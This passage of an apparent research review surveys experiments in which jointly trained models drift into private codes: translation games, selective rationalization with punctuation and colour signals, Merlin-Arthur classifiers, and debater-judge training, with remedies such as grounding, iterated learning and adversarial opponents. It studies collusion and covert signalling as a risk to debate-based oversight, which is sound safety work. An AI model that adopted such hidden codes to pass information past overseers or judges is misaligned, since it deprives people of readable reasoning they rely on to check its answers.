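| Both learn, with a language model of image captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
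| Both learn, with that language model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Unconstrained joint training raised the German score by 8.21 points and cut the English score by more than half. Training the listener alone added 6.07 points of the German gain, so most of that gain did not depend on drift. Letting the speaker change too added the other 2.14 points and lowered the English score by 14.80 points. The constrained pairs scored better in both languages, so the private code was a solution that training reached easily but not the best one available.

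The speaker's messages became repetitive and ungrammatical. The message for "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The listener still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at the table, but in a black shirt instead of a jacket.

### Fluent words without their old meanings

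Some words also changed meaning. In one run, the speaker used "punk" for "child". It described a child sitting on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", which the listener translated correctly into German. The speaker used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test examples where the English reference contained "child". Lee and colleagues found no case in the training data where "punk" referred to a child, so the pair must have developed this usage during the game.

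The language-model constraint is meant to prevent this by rewarding English that sounds natural. It adds the log-probability of the English message under a separate model of English text to the speaker's reward. This discourages strings like "sitting sitting on on", but it doesn't ensure that the message describes the right scene, because the separate model isn't given the French sentence. Lee and colleagues give a made-up example in which a speaker says "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The sentence would score well under the language model, and a listener that had learned the code would understand it.

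The constraint restored much of the grammar. On TED-talk sentences whose English reference contained an article or similar word, the unconstrained speaker produced that word 57% of the time, and the language model raised this to 72%. For verbs, the figure rose only from 17% to 18%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. The speaker also began to overuse common tokens, particularly quotation marks, which are frequent in text collections but rare in captions.

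Visual grounding addresses meaning instead. A separate network, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well the English message fits the picture that the original caption described. The speaker and listener never see the picture, but a better match raises the speaker's reward. With both constraints in place, the figure rose to 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives, and Lee and colleagues saw no word swaps like the one between "punk" and "child".

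Grounding alone raised the English score by only 1.82 points, probably because a string of relevant nouns can match a picture without being a sentence. It added 2.02 points on top of the Wikipedia language model and 1.19 on top of the model trained on captions. These gains are averages over only three runs, and the runs differed from one another by similar amounts. A statistical test on individual sentences favoured grounding, but it compared one run of each method, so it does not show how reliable the gain is across runs. The choice of text also mattered, as the language model trained on captions did better without pictures than the Wikipedia model did with them.

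Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift:

- **Structural drift** is a loss of fluency and grammar, as in "it is camping camping".
- **Semantic drift** is a loss of literal fit between the words and the thing they describe, as when a speaker calls the ground a "tree".
- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between how a person would interpret a message and how the speaker's partner interprets it.

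They studied these in a game with cartoon scenes. The speaker sees a target scene and a second scene, and writes a description. The listener has to pick the target. In most of the experiments the listener learned together with the speaker, and the experimenters then gave the same descriptions to people. The table gives the results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time.

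| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a code from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Learns to write captions, with no game reward | 77% | 78% |
| Learns captions first, then learns only from the game reward | 82% | 62% |
| Learns from captions and the game reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Chooses among captions from a fixed model | 92% | 81% |

The joint listener's success is a poor predictor of whether people will understand the speaker. The first speaker had the best score with its own partner, but people could do no better than guess from its messages. For the speaker in the last row, the experimenters froze the caption-writing network, had it generate 20 captions and trained only the part that chose among them. This kept the sentences mostly grammatical, but some still misdescribed the scene. The "tree" example comes from this speaker.

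Lazaridou and colleagues then ruled out structural and semantic drift by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, its listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed how both networks processed the images, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96%, while the human listeners' rate fell to 88%.

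In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the listener picked correctly. Training had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning for the pair, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target image was darker. The fall from 92% to 88% is small, and people still did better with these captions than with any the networks wrote themselves. But no check on grammar or truth could have caught this convention, because it affected which true sentence the speaker sent.

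Keeping the listener fixed gave mixed results. The experimenters first trained a listener on human captions that distinguished the two scenes, then used it without further training to reward the speaker. For a speaker that had already learned to write captions, people's success rose from 69% with a jointly trained listener to 75% with the fixed one, but for a speaker that learned from captions and reward together, it fell from 71% to 68%.

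### Supervised data during self-play

Grounding needs pictures, which most debates would not have. A more general remedy is to keep showing the networks human examples while they play. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) named this family of methods supervised self-play. The term covers any mixture of learning from human examples and from the game's reward, including alternating between the two.

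Researchers varied the order in which networks studied examples of a target language and practised with each other (self-play), using an object-description game and an image game with English captions. The networks learned the language best when they studied all the available examples before self-play. They did worse when they invented a code first and later learned to translate it into human language. In a simpler version of the object game, networks that first saw examples for only four of the words found sensible uses for some of the others through self-play. When self-play came first, the later examples corrected only the words they covered.

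Pairs trained on human examples can still develop different conventions. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs on the image game from different random starting weights, with 10,000 captions each. When speakers and listeners from different pairs then played together, their success varied, and overall they did slightly better with their original partners. Training a single new network to imitate many of these networks improved its performance in the image game, presumably because each pair's peculiar habits tended to cancel out.

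### Seeded iterated learning

Human examples may be scarce or concern a different subject. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that uses them only before the game begins. The method adapts a theory of language evolution in which each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. Regular patterns survive because learners can easily reconstruct them from a small sample, while irregular ones tend to disappear.

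The method starts with a speaker and listener that have already learned human language, called the students. It then repeats these steps:

1. Copy both students to make a teacher speaker and a teacher listener.
2. Train the two teachers together on the game's reward for a limited time, during which their language may begin to drift.
3. Let the teacher speaker write messages for a set of game situations, always choosing its most likely next word.
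4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages, again for a limited time.
5. Train the student listener on the game while the student speaker stays fixed, so that it adjusts to the new messages.

The next teachers then start from the updated students. In the translation game, each cycle had 4,000 steps of teacher training, 200 of imitation and 300 of listener training. The student speaker learns only from what the teacher speaker writes, never directly from the game's reward.

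Lu and colleagues first tested seeded iterated learning in a version of the Lewis signalling game with 3,125 objects. Each object has five properties, each with five possible values, and the correct language has one word for each value. The networks learned this language from 10 objects, which left them about 65% accurate, and then played with 30 others. In ordinary joint training, accuracy at the game rose above accuracy in the language, so the listener must have identified some objects from incorrect words. On the remaining objects, networks trained with seeded iterated learning scored higher on both measures than those trained with ordinary joint training.

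If teacher training was too short, imitation kept interrupting the teachers before they had learned much, and if it was too long, they had already drifted by the time the student copied them.

They then repeated the French-English-German game, but trained the speaker with an approximate gradient passed back from the listener instead of with reinforcement learning. They still observed drift, so drift was not specific to the algorithm that Lee and colleagues had used.

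| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Listener learns, speaker fixed | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Both learn, no protection | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Supervised self-play, low weight on human examples | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Supervised self-play, medium weight | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Supervised self-play, high weight | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

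Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score where it started. Supervised self-play with a medium weight came close. A separate network had to use the English message to pick the right picture from a set of 20. It succeeded 21.9% of the time before the game, 21.7% after seeded iterated learning and 9.7% after unprotected training.

In most cycles, the student's English scored as more natural than the teacher's under a separate language model, which supports the idea that imitation filters out irregular usage. But imitation should not filter out a private usage that is regular. If a teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", the student could learn this as easily as any other word. The method probably works because it copies the language before new usages have had time to become regular.

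The pressure to drift also remains under seeded iterated learning. When Lu and colleagues stopped its cycles after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising. Twenty-two people compared pairs of translations. When they could see the French original, they preferred seeded iterated learning to unprotected training 88% of the time, but its advantage over supervised self-play was too small to be statistically reliable. The speaker trained with seeded iterated learning still had trouble with rare words, and it described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad".

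### The supervised variant

The scores above come from the point in training when each run had its best German score, so they can miss what happens later. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, ran both methods for longer. Under supervised self-play, the English score repeatedly showed a sudden collapse after about 150,000 steps. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its speaker assigned lower probabilities to human translations, which suggests that the speaker's language had moved away from the way people write.

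The supervised variant combines the two methods. The teachers train on both the game and the original human examples, minimising L(game) + α·L(human examples), where each L measures error and α sets the weight of the human examples. The student then trains only to match the teacher speaker's messages, as before. This variant avoided the late collapse and reached the highest English score. It also assigned higher probabilities to human translations than plain seeded iterated learning did, though lower than supervised self-play did.

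To find the cause of the collapse, the experimenters compared the weight changes that would improve the game score with those that would improve the imitation of human text. Early in supervised self-play, the two were roughly unrelated, but at the time of the collapse they began to point in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the human examples came from talks, while the game used image captions. Raising α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. The timing suggests that this conflict caused the collapse, but the experiment does not establish it.

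For debate, this is a reason to be careful with human examples from another field. A few thousand ordinary human arguments might keep debaters readable at first, but they could conflict with the reward if the debates are about specialist code or mathematics.

### Work with newer models

These experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how quickly a large language model would drift. Some recent work still uses the same design. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) first trains a speaker and a listener separately to use colour words, then trains them jointly with a shared reward to study how the vocabulary adapts.

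Other projects keep the listener closer to human usage. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewards a weak speaker when a fluent listener understands it, and keeps the listener fixed because joint training would probably shift the meanings of words. It also cites evidence that a speaker can drift even with a fixed listener by exploiting statistical quirks in the listener's behaviour, which in debate is called judge exploitation.

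*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) bases the listener more directly on human behavior. The speaker is a model that handles images and text, and the listener has learned to predict where people look as they hear a description. The speaker's reward depends on these predicted eye movements, so training can identify which words help a person find the object. This produced better descriptions than rewarding only the final choice. Unless the speaker exploited errors in the predictions, a code like the one for "Mike has a hat" would earn little reward, because a person's gaze would not settle on either picture.

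Some researchers want models to form conventions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a speaker and a listener repeatedly identify the same set of images, and both can see the record of earlier attempts. People in such games tend to shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds. A shortened name can get its meaning from a fuller description earlier in the record. An outside reader could also consult that description, whereas a convention stored only in two networks' weights leaves no such record.

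Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language models with no listener at all. The models write out their reasoning and earn 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the reasoning affects the reward only through the answer. This is an analogue of a debater whose judge looks only at results. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

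where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a problem x, KL measures how far π's distribution is from P, and E averages over problems.

Their first theorem states that drift has no upper limit under this kind of reward, and their second states that drift is limited when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples. The first theorem counts any sequence of models whose reward never falls as a possible training run, even ones that no real algorithm would follow. It therefore shows only that the reward allows unlimited drift, not that training produces it.

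A third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the best achievable reward. This is compatible with the translation games, where constraints improved the task score, because the theorem concerns the best model that could exist within a limit, while Lee and colleagues measured what a particular algorithm found. A constraint can help an algorithm by narrowing its search. The theorem also counts changes in the answers as drift, so a model that always gave the best answer would be infinitely far from people who sometimes give other answers, even if its reasoning were in plain English. Sullivan and Koller respond that, on problems people usually get wrong, human-style reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed meaning. They do not establish how much drift a practical gain in reward requires.

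Their experiments bear more directly on arbitrary conventions, because runs that began with the same model and training problems developed different ways of writing. Drift was also greater than under imitation when the model had to learn reasoning it could not already produce, which suggests that difficult new tasks are riskier than practice on familiar ones.

### What an opponent would change

The listeners in these games learn from the correct answer, whether that is the target scene or the German sentence, so they resemble a judge that learns from ground-truth labels. The main difference from debate is that the speaker and listener share a reward. An opponent should end agreements like the one about "Mike has a hat", as long as the judge keeps receiving correct answers. The sentence is true of both scenes, so the opponent could copy it as easily as it could copy a star.

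Using "punk" to mean "child" could survive in a debate, just as a recoding of the whole debate can. If only one scene contains a child, a judge that has learned the new usage can check the claim "there is a punk" against both scenes, and neither debater has a reason to restore "child". These experiments did not test either case with an opposing debater.

Debate also differs from the translation game in how much a message has to convey. In the translation game, the English has to carry nearly all the information in the sentence, which limits how far the code can simplify. In a game with two scenes, the speaker only has to indicate which one is the target, and almost any reliable difference is enough. A debate judge likewise chooses between two sides, so it could in principle reach a verdict while ignoring most of the text.

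Large language models may resist structural drift better than these networks, which had learned English from a small collection of TED talks and produced strings like "cfighting" for rare words. That resistance could make other drift harder to notice, because a capable debater could give words a private meaning while still writing fluently. The experimenters had noticed the drift in their networks from repeated words and broken grammar.

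## Experiments in which one model selects evidence and another judges it

Two models can develop a private code even when the one that argues only selects text and writes none of its own. In selective rationalization, one network picks words from a text that a person wrote, and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. This is meant to make classifiers easier to interpret, because a person can read the few words behind each classification. But the two networks learn together, and the chosen words can become signals between them instead of reasons for the classification.

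### How selective rationalization works

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) applied two networks to reviews from a beer website whose members also rated each beer's appearance, smell and other qualities. The first network, the generator, takes the whole review and marks each word to keep or drop. The second, which later papers call the predictor, receives only the kept words and predicts the rating. In debate terms, the generator is an arguer that selects evidence (a selector, for short), and the predictor is its judge.

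Both networks train to reduce the same cost:

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The last two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, keep the selection short and favour whole phrases. The selector is trained without labels for which words are good reasons. If a reviewer gave a beer five stars for appearance, the selector should ideally pick a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

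About 1,000 of the reviews had labels showing which quality each sentence described. When the task was to predict the appearance rating, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an earlier type of method. However, a code that happened to consist of appearance words could score just as high on this measure as real reasons for the rating.

The set-up closely resembles, on a small scale, a debater and judge training together on ground-truth labels. As in Anthropic's 2023 plan, the arguer (here, the selector) reads a text that the judge cannot see, and the judge learns from correct answers. But the basic method has no opponent, so the selector and judge both gain from a correct verdict.

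### Codes made of punctuation and colours

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe a simple way for this setup to go wrong. The selector works out the class from the full text, then picks a single comma for one class or a single full stop for the other. Most texts contain both marks, so the selector can nearly always pick the right one. The judge only has to learn which mark goes with which class.

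In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called this failure degeneration and tested for it. They took the parts of beer reviews that described appearance and labelled each positive or negative. Training penalised the selector if it chose more than three separate pieces of text or more than 20% of the words.

The selector tended to choose colour words. It chose only "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", and "yellow" and a few other fragments from a negative review that compared the beer to swamp water. Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the selector had probably divided the colour words between the two labels. The judge was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

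This evidence suggests a code but does not prove there was one. Yu and colleagues inferred the code from the selected words and did not test, for example, whether swapping the colours would reverse the verdicts. Beer drinkers may also prefer the look of dark beers, in which case colour would be a weak but genuine reason for a verdict. The experimenters also did not balance the two labels, so a judge that always gave the more common one would have scored above 50%.

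The type of label seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the original task, which uses ratings on a continuous scale, 90.1% of the selected words matched the human annotations. They suggest that detailed ratings give the selector more feedback and make a code less likely. A debate verdict usually names one of two sides, so it is more like the positive-or-negative task.

### How accurate verdicts can rest on uninformative evidence

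Suppose that half of 1,000 reviews are positive and that every review contains both a comma and a full stop, so the presence of a comma doesn't help predict a review's label. The selector can identify the label correctly 90% of the time, and it shows the judge a comma for negative reviews and a full stop for positive ones. When the judge sees a comma, the review is now negative 90% of the time. The judge's verdicts are 90% accurate, but only the selector has read the reviews, and nobody can inspect how it classified them.

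By deliberately planting a code, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, showed how little accuracy reveals. Before joint training, they taught the selector to include the first word of a review if its label was positive and leave it out if negative. They stopped this preparation at different levels of accuracy, then trained the selector with a new judge in the usual way. They measured evidence quality with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of selected words that people had also marked with the share of human-marked words that the selector found.

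| Accuracy of the planted code before joint training | Accuracy of the judge's verdicts afterwards | F1 score of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No planted code | 90.0% | 65.5 |
| 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9 |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7 |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8 |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8 |

When the planted code was most accurate, the selected evidence barely overlapped with what people had marked, yet the verdicts were slightly more accurate than when the code was least accurate. Joint training did not remove the code, even though the networks could have done at least as well with real evidence. The experiment does not show how often such codes arise naturally, because the experimenters planted the initial code.

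### A second judge for the words left out

Yu and colleagues proposed adding a second judge that tries to predict the label from only the words the selector did not choose. The selector loses reward unless the second judge does worse than the first by a set margin. If the selector picks a comma and leaves out "looks pretty gross", the second judge can easily predict the label. The penalty therefore encourages the selector to include the words that really indicate the label.

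They tested this with the original selector and with one that first predicts the label with a separate classifier, then chooses words to support it. The second selector has more opportunity to use a code because it has already predicted an answer that it could signal. The excerpts averaged about eight words, and a model reading the full text was right 87.1% of the time.

| Selector | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the words left out |
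|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original method, with a second judge in training | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with a second judge in training | 85.3% | 73.6% |

With eight words chosen by the selector that predicted the label first, the judge was almost as accurate as with the full text, but the words left out were more useful than those left out by random selection. The selector had apparently passed on its answer while omitting most of the evidence. Training it against the second judge lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and made the leftover words much less informative. This matters for debate because a more capable debater is more likely to work out the answer before arguing, and so has less need to show the judge any reasons.

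Two people also tried to guess the labels with the selected words covered up. They were right 63.5% of the time with the original method and 58.0% with the selector that predicted the label first and trained against a second judge. Lower accuracy is better because it means less of the evidence remained.

The second judge only checks what the selector leaves out. A selector could include all the important words and still add a comma as a signal, and the first judge could then look only at the comma. The limit on length discourages this, but one extra comma adds little length.

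### An opponent that can choose the same words

Chang and colleagues address the signal itself by adding an opponent. For the verdict "positive", one selector takes evidence from positive reviews and a rival takes evidence from negative ones. Both try to convince the judge that their review is positive, and the judge tries to tell which selector the evidence came from. A second set of two selectors and a judge does the same for "negative".

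The rival removes the benefit of any mark that is equally common in both kinds of review, just as a lying debater can copy a mark that takes no effort to make. Chang and colleagues prove that the rival's best strategy is to show each word i as often as the first selector does, up to the word's frequency in the rival's own reviews, which belong to the other class. The resulting probability is min(pᵢ, Qᵢ), where pᵢ is the first selector's rate and Qᵢ is the word's frequency in the rival's reviews.

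The rival cannot fully copy the first selector's use of a word that is rare in the rival's own reviews. Suppose the two classes are the same size and "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If both selectors show the word whenever they can, about 86% of the reviews for which it is shown (30 out of every 35) are positive. The first selector therefore does best by choosing words that are much more common in positive reviews.

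The proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently of one another within each class. Real reviews don't fit this assumption, since "excellent" means something different after "far from". In practice, the method matched human annotations better than its competitors on five of six aspects of beers and hotels. It did worse on beer aroma, where 50.3% of its selected words matched, compared with 70.5% for the original method. Chang and colleagues think this was partly because the annotators had marked both praise and criticism as evidence about aroma, while the method selects only one at a time.

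### A shared encoder

Liu and colleagues attribute many codes to the early stages of training. An untrained selector picks words almost at random, and it may happen to choose hyphens more often from negative reviews. A judge that learns quickly starts to treat hyphens as a sign of a negative review, which rewards the selector for choosing more of them. A slower judge cannot adapt as quickly to the selector's accidental habits. In their experiments, the original method usually chose better evidence when the judge learned more slowly than the selector, and it did best when the judge's learning rate was about one-fifth of the selector's.

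Their remedy makes the two networks share an encoder, which turns words into numerical representations. The selector and judge each add only a small final layer. Because the shared encoder processes full reviews as well as excerpts, it should learn that a hyphen carries no information about the label, which makes it hard for the judge to use hyphens as a signal.

They also offer a proof that, once training has reached a perfect solution, the judge gives the same output for any two excerpts made up only of uninformative words, so such excerpts could not signal different labels. But the proof assumes perfect training, and one step relies on the inference that two selections must be the same because they lead to the same verdict. This does not follow, since many different selections can lead to one verdict.

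The experiments are more persuasive. When Liu and colleagues planted a first-word code in the shared-encoder version, the evidence it selected had F1 scores between 51.0 and 63.4, and its verdicts were 81.5% to 88.3% accurate. The original method's F1 score fell as low as 8.8. Without a planted code, sharing the encoder raised the F1 score from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma.

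Sharing weights made collusion harder in these experiments, probably because the shared weights also had to interpret whole reviews. The result may not carry over to a single language model acting as both debater and judge, since it has already learned to interpret text and could use the knowledge its two roles share to arrive at a code.

### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the most precise guarantee. Merlin selects part of an input to help the judge, Arthur, name its true class, while Morgana selects part of it to make him name the wrong class. Arthur sees one selection at a time without knowing who sent it, and he may answer "Don't know".

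Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and both kinds of image contain sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree that a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Morgana can exploit this by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "Don't know" to patches of sea and sky, and Merlin has to show something that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as part of the boat.

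The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's evidence. Take a random image and the feature that Merlin selects from it. Among all images containing that feature, precision is the share that belong to the same class as the first image, averaged over Merlin's selections. A patch of sea that is equally common in both classes has a precision of 50%. The theorem states that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

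The terms are:

- **ε_c** is the largest share of either class that Arthur fails to classify correctly with Merlin's help.
- **ε_s** is the largest share of either class for which Morgana makes Arthur name the wrong class.
- **α** compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on images that contain the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur.
- **κ** measures how much more a set of features is concentrated in a few images of one class than in the other.
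- **B** is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.

If Merlin fails 5% of the time, Morgana succeeds 1% of the time, and κ, α and B all equal 1, precision is at least 94%. If α is 0.1, meaning Morgana is only a tenth as good as Merlin at finding the relevant features, the guarantee falls to 85%. The guarantee therefore allows for imperfect players, as long as Morgana is capable.

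A 14-image example from the paper illustrates the role of κ. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six kinds of fruit. In the second class, six images each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so no single object reveals the class. Yet if Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur is right about 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can mislead him only about the other two. Here κ is 6, and the theorem guarantees only that the precision is at least 36%, while the true value is 50%.

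Wäldchen and colleagues note that adding a second judge to examine the leftover evidence would not solve this problem. Twelve of the images contain only one object, so once Merlin has shown it, nothing useful is left for the second judge.

The theorem also assumes exactly two classes and one correct class for each input. Developers can measure ε_c and ε_s on test data, but Wäldchen and colleagues have no way to confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. They conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a set of features like the fish and fruit even when a dataset contains one.

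One experiment used census records and a classifier that learned to accept only men. Merlin could show one item from each record and was penalized for showing the person's sex. When training left out Morgana, Merlin hid the sex by showing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned this code. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing the sex despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid the sex, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

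The experimenters had removed marital status and family relationship from these records because both strongly indicate sex. When they were included, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. The guarantee rules out evidence that is informative only because of who selected it, but not evidence that depends on a misleading correlation in the original data.

### Why a two-sided debate has a weaker guarantee

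In debate, the judge normally sees both sides' arguments before giving a verdict. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this can protect a code. In their example, each input is an ordered pair of numbers, with pairs such as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) in class A and pairs such as (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6) in class B. Each number in a given position appears once in each class, so a judge can't tell the class from one number alone.

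Merlin always reveals the smaller number, and Arthur chooses the pair with the largest sum among those that fit everything he has seen. If the true pair is (3, 4), Merlin reveals the 3. Both (3, 4) and (3, 2) fit, and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4). Morgana can reveal the 4, repeat the 3 or say nothing, but none of these changes his verdict. If Arthur saw only her evidence, she could reveal the 4, and he would wrongly choose (5, 4).

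The evidence Merlin selects is useful to Arthur, the judge, because Arthur has learned how Merlin selects it. Similarly, the true but ambiguous caption "Mike has a hat" is informative to someone who knows how it was chosen. An opponent cannot disrupt this kind of convention if the judge always sees the honest side's signal as well. Developers could test for such conventions by showing the judge one side's argument at a time. This would be a strict test for debate, though, since a judge may reasonably need the other side's reply to spot a lie.

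### Can selection create false patterns in clean data?

The colour and punctuation codes depend on patterns in what the selector shows, which may be absent from the original data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a sampling problem. Let Y be the label, T an uninformative pattern such as a full stop, and g the selector. In the original data, P(Y | T) = P(Y), so seeing the full stop does not change the probability of either label. But the judge learns from selected excerpts, where P(Y | T, g) can differ from P(Y) because the selector may choose full stops more often from positive reviews. Training then rewards the selector for doing so, which strengthens the false correlation.

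To demonstrate the risk, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to choose about 10% of each review, without rewarding accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A judge trained on these excerpts reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. Another judge, trained on full reviews, was right only about 58% of the time on the same excerpts. They concluded that the excerpts contained little real sentiment and that the first judge had learned trivial patterns.

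The first judge may instead have memorised which excerpts went with which training labels, since it did poorly on new reviews. The judge trained on full reviews may also have struggled because it had never seen disconnected pieces of text. The experiment shows that a judge can fit almost any evidence during training, but not that random selection creates a pattern that holds for new reviews.

Their second test is more relevant to codes. They trained an attacker to select words from each review that would make the judge give the wrong label. If the judge treats a full stop as positive, for example, the attacker can show it a full stop from a negative review. The attacker had a high success rate against the original method, but some of its successes could have come from real praise in a negative review, so the rate does not measure codes alone.

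The proposed correction uses the same attacker during training. The judge still learns the correct label from the selector's evidence, but learns to give each label equal probability when it sees the attacker's evidence. If the attacker selects a full stop, the judge therefore tends to learn that full stops are uninformative. With this correction, the attacker succeeded about half the time, as expected from guessing.

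The judge should still respond to real evidence after the correction. Suppose the attacker finds "excellent" in negative reviews as often as the selector shows it from positive ones. Half the examples then train the judge to assign "positive" a probability of 1 and half train it to assign 0.5, so it learns to assign 0.75. If the word is rarer in negative reviews, the probability is higher.

Adding the correction to the original method raised the F1 score in all 12 comparisons on beer and hotel reviews, by 0.9 to 13.6 points. The largest gain was for hotel service, where verdict accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. Each comparison used only one random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the fact that all 12 scores rose suggests that the correction helps.

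### What changes when arguers write their own text

A selector can only quote from the review, so it can't add words of its own or claim that a beer has a thick head when the review contradicts this. Any code it shares with the judge has to consist of choices among existing words. A language-model debater can also choose its phrasing, order, length and punctuation, which gives it many more ways to send a signal.

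Debaters that write freely can also lie more easily. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the opponent fails to copy "excellent" only because most negative reviews don't contain the word, but a dishonest debater can write it at any time. This protection against lying would carry over to debate only for evidence that a liar cannot produce, such as quotations that the judge can look up.

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks that learned to classify short reviews. Liu and colleagues also tested the shared-encoder method with BERT, a larger model that had already learned from a large collection of text and so might find real evidence more easily. With excerpts of about 10% of each review, BERT's F1 score against human annotations was 26.4 for beer appearance, compared with 50.8 for a small recurrent network, and it was also much lower for aroma and palate. This poor agreement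 doesn't prove that BERT used a code, and BERT is much smaller than current language models. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that prior knowledge of human language will make a selector choose evidence that people recognise.

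## Provers and debaters trained with a judge that learns from correct answers

Provers and debaters, unlike selectors, compose their own messages. In the earliest experiments that trained them with a judge on ground-truth labels, a message was a single token or a pair of coordinates. Later experiments used language models that write whole arguments or solutions to maths problems.

### Toy provers and their tells

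Anil and colleagues tried their prover-verifier game on two small tasks: reporting a 0 or a 1 with one of 16 tokens, and telling the verifier where in an image to look for a coloured plus sign.

They warned that accurate verdicts during training are weak evidence that the verifier checks the proof. It may instead have learned to spot a feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany the right answer. They therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover to get a "yes" and by running an optimiser that searched directly for messages the verifier would accept.

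Verifiers that had trained against a prover that always argued for "yes" accepted every true "yes" under both attacks and scored between 0.99 and 1.0 for rejecting false ones. Verifiers that had trained with a purely helpful prover also accepted every true "yes" but scored 0 for rejecting false ones, so the helpful prover's messages were reliable only when the sender was honest. Anil and colleagues call this score precision in one place and specificity in another, but only specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, can be 0 while every true "yes" is accepted.

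In the image task, the experimenters could see what the messages meant. When there was no plus of the right colour, the trained prover sent the location of the most convincing patch instead. The verifier's design largely fixed the meaning of the messages, because it could process only part of the image. A verifier that reads free text doesn't restrict their meaning in this way.

### A debater and a judge trained in parallel

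The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also reports a first trial of its joint training plan. Radhakrishnan started the debater and the judge from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 and trained them on 1,586 two-choice questions. The debater wrote one argument for each answer, without seeing the other argument. A program marked the quotations that matched the passage so that the judge could recognise invented ones.

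For comparison, a "blind" judge learned from the same questions and answers but saw no arguments. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions that the models had not trained on.

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge's advantage from reading the arguments grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points. Each figure is the judge's average over a range of debaters, so the gain probably came from better judging and not only from a code shared with the latest debater. But with only 500 questions, a change of a point or two could be chance.

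Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them, and thought the arguments and evidence generally improved with training. A commenter on the post asked whether the debater had started communicating in ways people could not understand. The reply was that nothing like this had appeared, though it might with further training. This is the most direct observation of a jointly trained debater and judge, but the reading was informal and the training had run for only 50 steps.

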